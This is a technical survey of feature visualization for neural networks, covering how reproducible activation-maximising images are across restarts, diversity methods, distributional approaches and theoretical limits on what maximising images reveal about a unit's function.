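| Distribution | The same kinds of image in similar proportions over many restarts | A fifth of the runs show geese in flight |
| Retraining | The same content or distribution from a newly trained copy of the network | Networks of this design recognise geese by their necks |

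A restart runs the same synthesis again from a different starting input. Some claims need no repetition. For example, anyone can check that a saved image has a goose logit of 40 by feeding it to the network. Reaching a level is necessary but not sufficient for the claims in its row, since a prior can put the same long neck in every image.

A result can also pass at one level and fail at the next. With the image size fixed, the four-pixel classifier passes the first three levels. But adding 5 to the fourth weight of every class changed its dog picture without changing any of its predictions, so retraining might not produce the original picture again.

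Fixing the random seed helps with pixels and does nothing for the distribution, because a hundred runs with one seed are at best one run. The number of different starts matters too. If a share $p$ of all restarts leads to a certain kind of image, the probability that $n$ independent restarts all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a kind of image appears in 10% of restarts, there is a 59% chance that five restarts won't produce it, and 29 restarts are needed to bring that chance below 5%. If all five restarts show a neck, the true share of restarts with necks could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence.

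### Five restarts on a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran five restarts for each of seven visual regions of the brain. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity, as measured by functional MRI, at about 20,000 points on the cortex. It works from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network that learned from video. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and synthesised still greyscale images to maximise

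$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\hat y_v \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar R|}\sum_{v \in \bar R}\hat y_v \;-\; 0.001\,\|S\|^2$$

where $R$ is the set of points in the chosen region, $\bar R$ is the rest of the cortex, $\hat y_v$ is the predicted activity at point $v$ and $S$ is the list of wave coefficients that describes the image. They subtract the average over the rest of the cortex because the predictions for nearby regions rise together, so an image that maximised the first term alone would drive many regions at once. Every run took 3,000 steps with the same settings.

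The pixels differed between restarts, but the kind of content stayed the same. All images for the fusiform face area had face-like parts, such as eyes, nose ridges and jaw outlines, in varying arrangements. Images for MT, a region that responds to motion, had radial or diagonal streaks. Images for the parahippocampal place area, which in people responds to scenes and buildings, were the most consistent but still hard to interpret. They showed only parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to identify as places.

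Even runs with identical seeds diverged. Bladon and Bent attribute this to 16-bit arithmetic on the graphics card. Graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding can make the total depend on that order. For example, a 16-bit floating-point number can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A tiny difference in one gradient can then grow over thousands of steps.

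The face image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like, so Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection. This avoids one arbitrary choice but adds a bias, because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one. For example, their figure shows five images per region, but according to the caption, one of the five face images was replaced with the clearest face the procedure had produced. They also use that replacement as their example of a clear face that did not have the highest activation.

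The study is good evidence of stable content in this one model, although the researchers judged the images themselves and knew which region each was for. Five restarts are too few to estimate a distribution. A claim about the brain would also need similar results from other models. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compares models of the mouse visual cortex and finds that a model's accuracy at predicting neural responses doesn't fully characterise its internal representations. Bladon and Bent also say that claims about the cortex would require showing the images to people or comparing them with brain recordings.

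### Other seeds, settings and training runs

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a similar test on ImageNet classifiers. Six runs per class used the same starting noise image, settings and fixed seed, but the resulting images were similar rather than identical. The thesis describes this as a useful way to explore what a unit responds to. It doesn't isolate the cause, though, and differences between runs that should have been identical probably don't show how much the images would vary with other starting images.

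In the thesis, the pictures for 26 everyday classes stayed broadly stable when the strength of the priors changed. Using a larger image (768 by 768 pixels instead of 224 by 224) and more steps (10,000 instead of 2,000) had a visible effect. One picture for "lemon" made with these settings contained whole lemons and cut slices, both near and far away.

Visualizations were much less stable for chest X-rays. In the thesis, they came from a VGG16 network trained to tell male from female patients. They varied greatly with the step size, the weight decay and the size of the random shifts, and were hard to interpret at any setting. When only the last layer was trained on X-rays, accuracy was 79.8%. Training all layers raised it to 95.8% and made the visualizations more abstract. Stable results for photographs of lemons and zebras are therefore little evidence that results will be stable for other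 kinds of image.

How much the images vary between runs also depends on the unit being visualised. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. They compared single channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran each channel or feature with five seeds and at up to three denoising stages. One channel produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise that changed with the seed at the other two. Across all seeds, one autoencoder feature produced diagonal strokes at all three stages, and another produced a human figure at two of them.

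These seeds varied the starting image less than random noise would. Each search began from an image that the generator had made with the same feature amplified, and without such a starting image every search collapsed into noise. The starting images could therefore explain some of the agreement. They probably didn't supply the human figure, because amplifying that feature mostly gave plain grey-blue images. The comparison with channels is also less reliable than it looks, because the two kinds of unit had different priors and the published cases are selected examples.

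Evidence is weakest on whether retraining a network changes its class visualizations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images for concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations. A small linear classifier, called a probe, finds each direction by learning to recognise a concept such as "boat". Probes trained on different amounts of data gave noticeably consistent images, but the underlying network stayed the same. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) covers up to 10,000 training seeds for CIFAR-10 classifiers, but it measures accuracy. None of these studies retrains the same network from new random weights and compares the class visualizations, which a claim about a network design would need.

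### One image for each cluster of photographs

If a single image can't represent a class, an obvious remedy is to return several. Photographs of grocery stores, for example, include rows of fruit, a cashier at a till and a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such distinct kinds of input the facets of a unit and synthesise a separate image for each. For the "grocery store" unit of CaffeNet, the method works as follows:

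1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a layer near the output for each one.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar lists close together.
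4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten averages.

All ten runs used the same objective and differed only in the starting image. The subjects of the resulting pictures included produce, a cashier and a shop front. One picture scored highest for "custard apple" and another for "fig", with "grocery store" second for both.

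The starting images already contain the facets, but the search can do more than sharpen them, because the network and the prior can override the starting image. Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. The search usually ended at one facet or the other and rarely at a mixture. Starting images of stuffed or cut-open peppers led to whole peppers. For some units in inner layers, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog.

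A missing facet is harder to interpret. If no stuffed pepper appears, the network may never have linked stuffing with the class. The starting image may also have been too weak a hint, or the search may lead to whole peppers from a wider range of starting images. Nguyen and colleagues mention all three explanations and can't decide between them.

The number of facets comes from the clustering step. K-means returns ten clusters from any large enough set of points, even a featureless cloud, so a unit with one facet would also get ten pictures. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and leave open how many facets a unit really has. For a class unit, the clusters also describe how an inner layer represents the labelled photographs, and the unit's own activation enters only in step 6. (For units in inner layers, they first select the 1,000 images that activate the unit most.)

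A shop-front picture with a high activation shows that the unit responds to at least one image of that kind. One could test whether the shop front came from the unit or the starting image by starting from the same average and maximising the unit for "bakery" instead. If the same shop front appears, the picture gives little information about "grocery store" in particular. Repeating the clustering with other seeds and numbers of clusters would show which facets recur.

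### Pushing the images apart

*Feature Visualization* says of this approach that it had limited success, and proposes a simpler one that needs no photographs. *Feature Visualization* synthesises several images together and adds a diversity term to the objective, which rewards differences between them. For each image, one first computes a Gram matrix $G$, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

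$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

Here $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images, each written out as a list:

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_m)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_n)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G_m)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G_n)\|}$$

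Suppose a layer has two channels, and in one image both have an activation of 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The entries of its Gram matrix are 1, 1, 1 and 1. Moving both activations to the bottom right leaves the matrix unchanged, so the term gives the two images a similarity of 1. If the channels are active at different positions from each other, the entries are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the similarity to the first image falls to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features but not new positions. A different measure of distance would give a different set of images.

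In one example, ordinary activation maximisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a fur-like texture. The photographs that activated the unit fitted this broader pattern and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour, so the first image alone would have been misleading.

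The article also warns that the pressure to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. To see how, suppose a unit's activation equals $x_1$, whatever $x_2$ is, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Two images optimized to activate the unit and to differ from each other end at (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both activate the unit fully, and they differ only in $x_2$, which has no effect on the unit. A reader might still mistake them for two facets of the unit. Differences within a diverse set therefore show at most which variations keep the activation high. Features that all the images share are more likely to be necessary for high activation, although the prior can also produce them.

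### How different the images can be without losing activation

A diversity term with a large weight can also produce images that no longer activate the unit strongly. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, therefore limit how much activation the search may give up. They maximise

$$\sum_{i} a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

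over a set of images $x_i$. $P$ is a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. They try a range of values for $\lambda$ and keep the largest one for which the average activation stays above 90% of what the search reaches without the diversity term.

They use the smallest distance because a large average can hide duplicates. For example, six striped patterns that differ only in stripe position, spaced evenly over one 360-degree cycle, have an average pairwise difference of 108 degrees. Three copies of one pattern and three of its opposite have the same average, but their smallest difference is 0 degrees instead of 60.

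Cadena and colleagues first tested the diversity term on striped patterns, using a model they built of a complex cell. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bars fall. The model's response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every position of the bars but was slightly higher at one of them. Without the diversity term, four of six images came out the same, but with a suitable $\lambda$ the six images covered the whole range of positions evenly.

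Agreement between restarts does not prove that a unit responds to only one thing. Nguyen and colleagues write that Erhan and colleagues usually got the same image from different random starts. But a unit like the model cell can respond to a wide range of inputs even when most restarts end at the same one, which activates it slightly more than the others.

In VGG-19, an image classifier, all 256 units of one early layer allowed more diversity than units in a network of the same design with random weights. The smallest distance between images could grow by a factor of 2 to 100 with at most a 10% loss in average activation. The diversity term, which forces images to differ, was the same for both networks, so it can't explain why the trained network allowed more variety. But this comparison doesn't show that every difference in a given set is meaningful. And because the 10% limit applies only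 to the average, a set of six images could meet it with five at full activation and one at 40%.

Cadena and colleagues then compared early layers of VGG-19 with those of ResNet-50. To test whether a unit responds to a texture regardless of its position, they synthesised a larger image in which every crop should activate the unit, and divided the unit's average activation on the crops by its average activation on the diverse set. A high ratio means that it does. Many VGG-19 units had high ratios, but almost no ResNet-50 units did. However, averaging pairs of images from a ResNet-50 unit's set still gave images that activated the unit strongly, which suggests that these units tolerate small local deformations of a shape.

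The study concludes that the two architectures learn quite different features despite similar training and accuracy. The difference between these two networks is well supported, because it appears across many units and the test compares activations within each network. To apply to the architectures in general, the difference would also have to hold when the networks are retrained, and the study used only one trained network of each kind.

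### A distribution in place of a maximiser

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to describe a unit by a probability distribution over images. The distribution should raise the unit's activation while staying as close as possible to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $q$ and $p$ is

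$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous images. It is zero if the distributions are identical, grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$, and is infinite if $q$ includes images that $p$ rules out. If $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, the objective is

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

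where $m$ is the average activation one wants to reach. If natural images fall short of $m$ on average and some distribution close enough to $p$ can reach it, the solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\exp(\beta s(x))}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta > 0$ is the value at which the average activation is exactly $m$. To see that nothing else does as well, write $\log(q/p)$ as $\log(q/q_\beta) + \log(q_\beta/p)$, where the last term equals $\beta s - \log Z$. Averaging over $q$ gives

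$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

Any permitted $q$ has an average activation of at least $m$, so the last two terms together are smallest when the average is exactly $m$. The first term is zero only if $q = q_\beta$.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image, and a goose unit's activation is 0 for landscapes without geese, 1 for distant geese and 2 for close-ups. The table compares the reference distribution with three ways of raising the activation.

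| | Natural images | KL-minimal, $m = 1.1$ | Only activations of 1 or more | Only the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 90% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Distant goose | 9% | 32% | 90% | 0% |
| Close-up | 1% | 39% | 10% | 100% |
| Average activation | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| KL from natural images | 0 | 1.51 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Discarding all images below a threshold gives the same average activation as the KL-minimal distribution, but the resulting distribution is further from that of natural images. Most of the remaining images also only just pass the threshold, which Zhou and colleagues count among the method's main faults. Their own constraint applies only to the average activation, which is a drawback here because 29% of the images in the example don't activate the unit at all.

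Like Srinivas and Fleuret, Zhou and colleagues view activation maximisation as a search for the peak of a probability density. They add that in high-dimensional space, such a peak can look very different from typical samples.

The distribution $q_\beta$ is unique only for a given unit, target $m$ and reference $p$. The theorem makes the distribution reproducible, but two groups that each draw four images from it will get different ones. Changing the reference also changes the distribution. If 1% of natural images showed distant geese and 9% showed close-ups, the share of distant geese in the KL-minimal distribution would drop from 32% to about 2%, with the same unit and target.

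The distribution of natural images is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator similar to Stable Diffusion, and adjust each denoising step to increase activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a vision network. For each feature, raters saw four images per method without knowing which method had made them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a meaning. Four people's scores averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that searches over text prompts. Two language models also preferred the new method.

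The scores show that the images are easier to describe and produce activations similar to those of the other methods, but not that the described content drives the feature. The diffusion model may have added some of that content itself, just as the generator may have added grass to lawn mowers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image reference may miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledged much the same about MACO.

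### What another group needs to know

Szokalski and Modrzejewski set a good example by publishing their code, a configuration file for each stage, the seeds for the starting images and a table of final settings. Even there, one setting, the noise added during the search, varied from feature to feature, because they ran each comparison with and without it and reported the better result. A reader needs to know which version each picture comes from. For a class visualization, a report should state:

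- **The network and the target:** the exact weights, how the network processes its input, the unit or class, and whether the search maximises a logit, a probability or a difference.
- **The search:** the starting image, image size, parametrisation, every prior with its weight, the range of random transformations, the optimiser, the step size and the number of steps. Activation alone won't reveal a change in these. Bladon and Bent's greyscale and colour face images reached 0.339 and 0.343, but only the colour one had a strong high-frequency texture.
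- **The computation:** the code, software versions, hardware, numerical precision and seeds, together with the image file itself, since the same seed may not give the same pixels again.
- **The selection:** how many runs there were, how the researchers chose the published images, and the images and activations from all other runs, including failed ones.
- **The source of variety, if there are several images:** the photographs, clustering method and number of clusters, or the distance measure, diversity weight and activation limit, or the reference distribution, target activation and sampling method.
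- **The training runs:** how many separately trained networks the result covers, and whether they differ in seed, data or architecture.

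## What a maximally activating image says about the rest of the function

Suppose a published class visualization comes with all of these details, and the search behind it has found the true maximum. The picture still shows only the top of the function. A reader who wants to know how the unit treats other images has to infer it, and the top may be a poor basis for that. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x^9$ both have their lowest value, 0, at $x=0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x=1$. In between they are very different:

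| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| $x^9$ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1 |

Suppose one unit computes $x$ and another computes $x^9$, with $x$ at most 1. Activation maximisation returns $x=1$ for both. If ordinary photographs all lie at 0.7 or below, the first unit responds to many of them and the second responds to practically none.

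Synthetic images can activate a unit far more than photographs do. Bladon and Bent's synthesised face image activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. They add that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. A unit's maximum activation also doesn't show how often the unit is active. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got the strongest visualization of one autoencoder feature in Stable Diffusion at a denoising stage where the feature was active less often than at another stage.

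### From two pictures to a prediction

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this observation into a theory. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user of a visualization method receives four things, namely an image with the lowest activation, an image with the highest activation, and the two activations:

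$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

Most users have less than this in practice, because gradient ascent may stop below the true maximum and few publications show an image that minimizes the activation.

The user then has to predict $f(x)$ for every other image. Any rule that turns the four items into such a prediction is a decoder, $D$. It could be a formula, another network or an experienced person. The theory assumes nothing about how a decoder works, only that the same four items always lead to the same prediction. Geirhos and colleagues measure the error at the input where the prediction is worst:

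$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty = \sup_x\ |f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x)|$$

Their Proposition 1 gives a baseline that anyone can reach without looking at the pictures. If the user always predicts the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, the error is never more than half the range:

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better for most kinds of function. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all functions, of all neural networks, of all monotonic functions or of all functions made of linear pieces. For every $f$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and every decoder $D$, there is another function $f'$ in $\mathcal{G}$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

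$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof needs only two functions. With the extremes at 0 and 1, they are

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\ 2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\ 2x)$$

$f_1$ stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then rises to 1, while $f_2$ rises to 1 by $x=0.5$ and stays there. A user who receives only the inputs 0 and 1 with their activations, 0 and 1, can't tell which function produced them. At $x=0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are piecewise linear, never decrease, and can be computed by a very small network, so knowing that a unit has these properties doesn't help the user decide between them.

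Theorem 2 is about an easier task, in which the user only has to tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Write $m$ for the midpoint of the range, and $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ for the function that is 1 where $f$ exceeds $m$ and 0 elsewhere. For every $f$ that isn't constant and every decoder, some $f'$ of the same kind has the same four items and

$$\left\|\mathbf{1}_{f'>m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f'))>m}\right\|_\infty \ge 1$$

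(The paper's main text gives a different norm here, but its proof uses this one.) In words, the decoder puts $f'$ on the wrong side of the midpoint for at least one input. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ also prove this, because they lie on opposite sides of 0.5 at $x=0.5$.

### The few functions that two pictures reveal

Geirhos and colleagues repeat the analysis for increasingly strong assumptions about the function.

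| What the user knows about $f$ | Can predict $f(x)$, exactly or within any chosen error | Can tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
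| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, like each logit of the four-pixel classifier. With one input it is a straight line, and two points determine a line. With two inputs, $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) one is 1 and the other is 0. (The paper's proof also states that a user can recover the function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0). This isn't always true. The functions $0.3x_1+0.7x_2$ and $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$ have the same extremes, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and differ at (1, 0).)

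The result for affine functions depends on each pixel value having its own upper and lower limit. Geirhos and colleagues note that a different constraint or a penalty can make such functions predictable, as in the four-pixel classifier. If the image's Euclidean norm is fixed at 238.9, the dog picture is proportional to the dog weights. The highest logit is about 693.6, and the lowest is about −687.2 if pixel values can be negative. The bias, 3.2, is halfway between them. Half the difference divided by 238.9 gives 2.89, the norm of the weight vector, so the user can work out the whole function. If each pixel instead has its own limits of 0 and 255, the user can learn only the signs of the weights from the picture. Fixing the norm doesn't make a deep network predictable in this way, because no single weight vector describes it.

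A convex function can't rise above the straight line between two of its points, which limits its values between them. For convex functions, the paper proves a minimum error of a quarter of the range instead of half. But $x$ and $x^9$ are both convex on $[0,1]$, and at $x=0.76$ they differ by 0.675, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.338 for one of them. As the power increases, the error at the input where the two functions differ most approaches half the range, so convexity barely reduces the worst-case error.

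A limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change, called a Lipschitz constant, helps if it is small enough. For example, suppose $f$ has a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. If $L=1$, then $f(x)=x$ is the only possibility. If $L=1.5$, then $f(0.2)$ is at most 0.3, so it is closer to the minimum than to the maximum, but $f(0.5)$ can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If $L$ is 2 or more, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both possible again, and the guarantee is no better than the baseline.

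Ordinary image classifiers far exceed this limit. Suppose a class probability is 0 for one picture and 1 for another, and at least one pixel value differs between them by its full range. If we measure a change to an image by its largest change to any pixel value, $L$ would again have to be below 2. But if an adversarial attack lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.1 by changing each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 levels, $L$ is at least 51.

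### How much depends on the worst case

The theorems show that every function has a misleading partner, but not that training produces such partners. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their examples are not contrived and are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave how often such examples arise to future research.

The table's row on networks that fit some data as well as possible doesn't settle this, because the proof uses data chosen to suit the function. The inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, and $f_1$ or $f_2$ gives the probability of each label. If we know that a classifier was trained on ImageNet photographs, we have more information than the theorem takes into account, but nobody has turned that information into a guarantee.

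For the same reason, the theorems are compatible with experiments in which people use visualizations to predict a unit's behaviour better than chance, as some did with MACO. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer who is right about $f$ must be wrong about some other function $f'$ with the same visualizations. But that error doesn't matter if training never produces $f'$.

They also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier, they started from strongly activating photographs, ran activation maximisation for 512 steps and measured the angle between successive gradients, which would be zero for a linear function. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret, according to scores from an earlier study (a correlation of −0.36). Angles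 over the whole search were less informative, and the search's distance from a straight line had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). This support is weak, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

Two other assumptions seem to make the result too pessimistic. $f_1$ and $f_2$ reach a maximum or minimum over half of the interval, so the user sees one of many equally good inputs. The error is also measured at the worst input, though most users would care more about the average error. Other measures do not in general give the same result up to a constant, although Geirhos and colleagues say they would. For example, a function that is 1 on a very narrow interval and 0 elsewhere differs from the zero function by 1 at the worst input but by very little on average.

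However, another pair of functions, $x^9$ and $1-(1-x)^9$, avoids both objections. Each has only one minimum, at 0, and one maximum, at 1. They differ by 0.8 on average over the interval, so any decoder has an average error of at least 0.4 for one of them. They lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for 85% of inputs, so for one of them the decoder chooses the wrong side at least 42% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The most important point is therefore that the function could be anything. The calculation gives every input equal weight, so the average error over photographs could be much lower or higher.

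The theory also assumes that the user sees no other images, although researchers often show several visualizations along with the photographs that activate the unit most. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to such cases, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ nearby. The activations of the top photographs can rule out some candidate functions. For instance, a photograph at $x=0.98$ distinguishes $x$, which is 0.98 there, from $x^9$, which is 0.83. But the top photographs can't distinguish two functions that agree above 0.95 and differ below it. Photographs from the middle of the range are more informative, since the activation of a photograph at 0.7 gives the function's value at that point.

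### A superlevel set instead of a single point

The user learns much more from a whole superlevel set than from a single maximizing input. A superlevel set contains all inputs on which the function reaches at least a stated value. At a threshold of 0.5, the set for $x$ runs from 0.5 to 1 and the set for $x^9$ from about 0.93 to 1. The input 0.7 is in the first set but not the second, so the user can tell the functions apart.

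This works for any function. The superlevel set at the midpoint $m$ divides all inputs into those where $f$ is at least $m$ and those where it is lower, which is the distinction that Theorem 2 says two pictures can't guarantee. It also halves the worst error. Inside the set, the user predicts a value three quarters of the way up the range, and outside it a value one quarter of the way up, and is never wrong by more than a quarter of the range. With $k$ evenly spaced thresholds, the error is at most

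$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2(k+1)}$$

and the sets for all thresholds together determine the function completely, since $f(x)$ is the highest threshold whose set contains $x$.

For an image classifier, though, researchers can show only some members of such a set. Fort and colleagues estimated that the sets they measured had more than 3,000 effective dimensions, and no collection of pictures can show where a set that large ends. In the one-input example, a random sample would still be informative. If 20 random members of the set at 0.5 all lie above 0.93, the function is very unlikely to be $x$. But restarts and diversity terms don't draw members at random, so a kind of image missing from the pictures could still be in the set.

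Zhou and colleagues proposed describing a unit by a distribution whose density, divided by that of natural images, is proportional to $\exp(\beta s(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$. Knowing both densities exactly would therefore determine the activation of every image with nonzero density under the natural-image distribution, up to a scale and an offset. Their raters saw four sample images per feature, far too few to work out either density.

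### Do photographs and visualizations activate the same inner units?

The theorems concern what could happen in some network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined a trained one, Inception-V1. They reason that a good visualization of the cat class should activate many of the same inner units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws. If the visualization produces a high cat logit through other units, it is poor evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs.

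At each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation by its rank within the image and correlates the ranks, so it is 1 if both images put the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result:

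$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if the three averages at some layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the scaled similarity would be 0.1. A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the pairs, because they estimated that comparing photographs from all the different classes at all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years.

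Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the scaled similarity was close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third, as expected, because the search maximises a unit at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how neural networks process natural images. Their evidence is much narrower, since it covers one network, one visualization method and ten class units. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

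An anonymous reviewer asked whether visualizations score badly only because they are unlike the photographs the network learned from. The researchers recalculated the photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains photographs of objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers conclude that an ordinary shift in the kind of image can't explain the result. But these comparisons pair two photographs from the same new collection, so both images have undergone the same shift. Pairing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class would be a closer test, though NINCO can't be used this way because it has no classes in common with ImageNet.

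The measure also treats the same feature at two positions as two different activations. A visualization that repeats paws across the image could therefore score low even if the network uses the same paw detectors for photographs. Differences in paw position between photographs also lower the baseline, but photographs seldom repeat a feature everywhere. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position affects the score.

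It's also debatable whether a good visualization has to pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, and give an example of a misleading picture that would pass. Suppose all cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the same inner units as the photographs. A picture of grass alone would show more accurately what drives the unit, but it might score lower because it lacks the cow. So a low score can mean that the network reaches the high activation in an unusual way, or that the picture leaves out things that don't affect the unit. The published result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

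### The same check on images that start from photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies a similar check to a newer method. This method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and raises the unit's activation while keeping the activations of an earlier layer, $A_\ell$, close to those of the photograph:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\|A_\ell(\tau(x)) - A_\ell(\tau(x_0))\|\right]$$

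Both images go through the same random transformation $\tau$. Similarity is the Pearson correlation, averaged over the layers. Conventional visualizations again scored low. The new images, called accentuations, were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other.

The high score is partly a result of the method, because the images start as photographs and the objective penalises moving away from the photograph's activations. Removing the penalty lowered the scores. VITAL's high score is also partly a result of its method, which fits its pictures to the activations of photographs.

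An image that scores higher than photographs also isn't necessarily more natural than they are. Suppose the activations of each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an equally large part of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common part has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. For this reason, an accentuation that exaggerates the common part can score higher than photographs. *Feature Accentuation* cautions that realistic images don't guarantee good explanations, and that revealing a misleading cue may require moving further from the photograph than the penalty allows.

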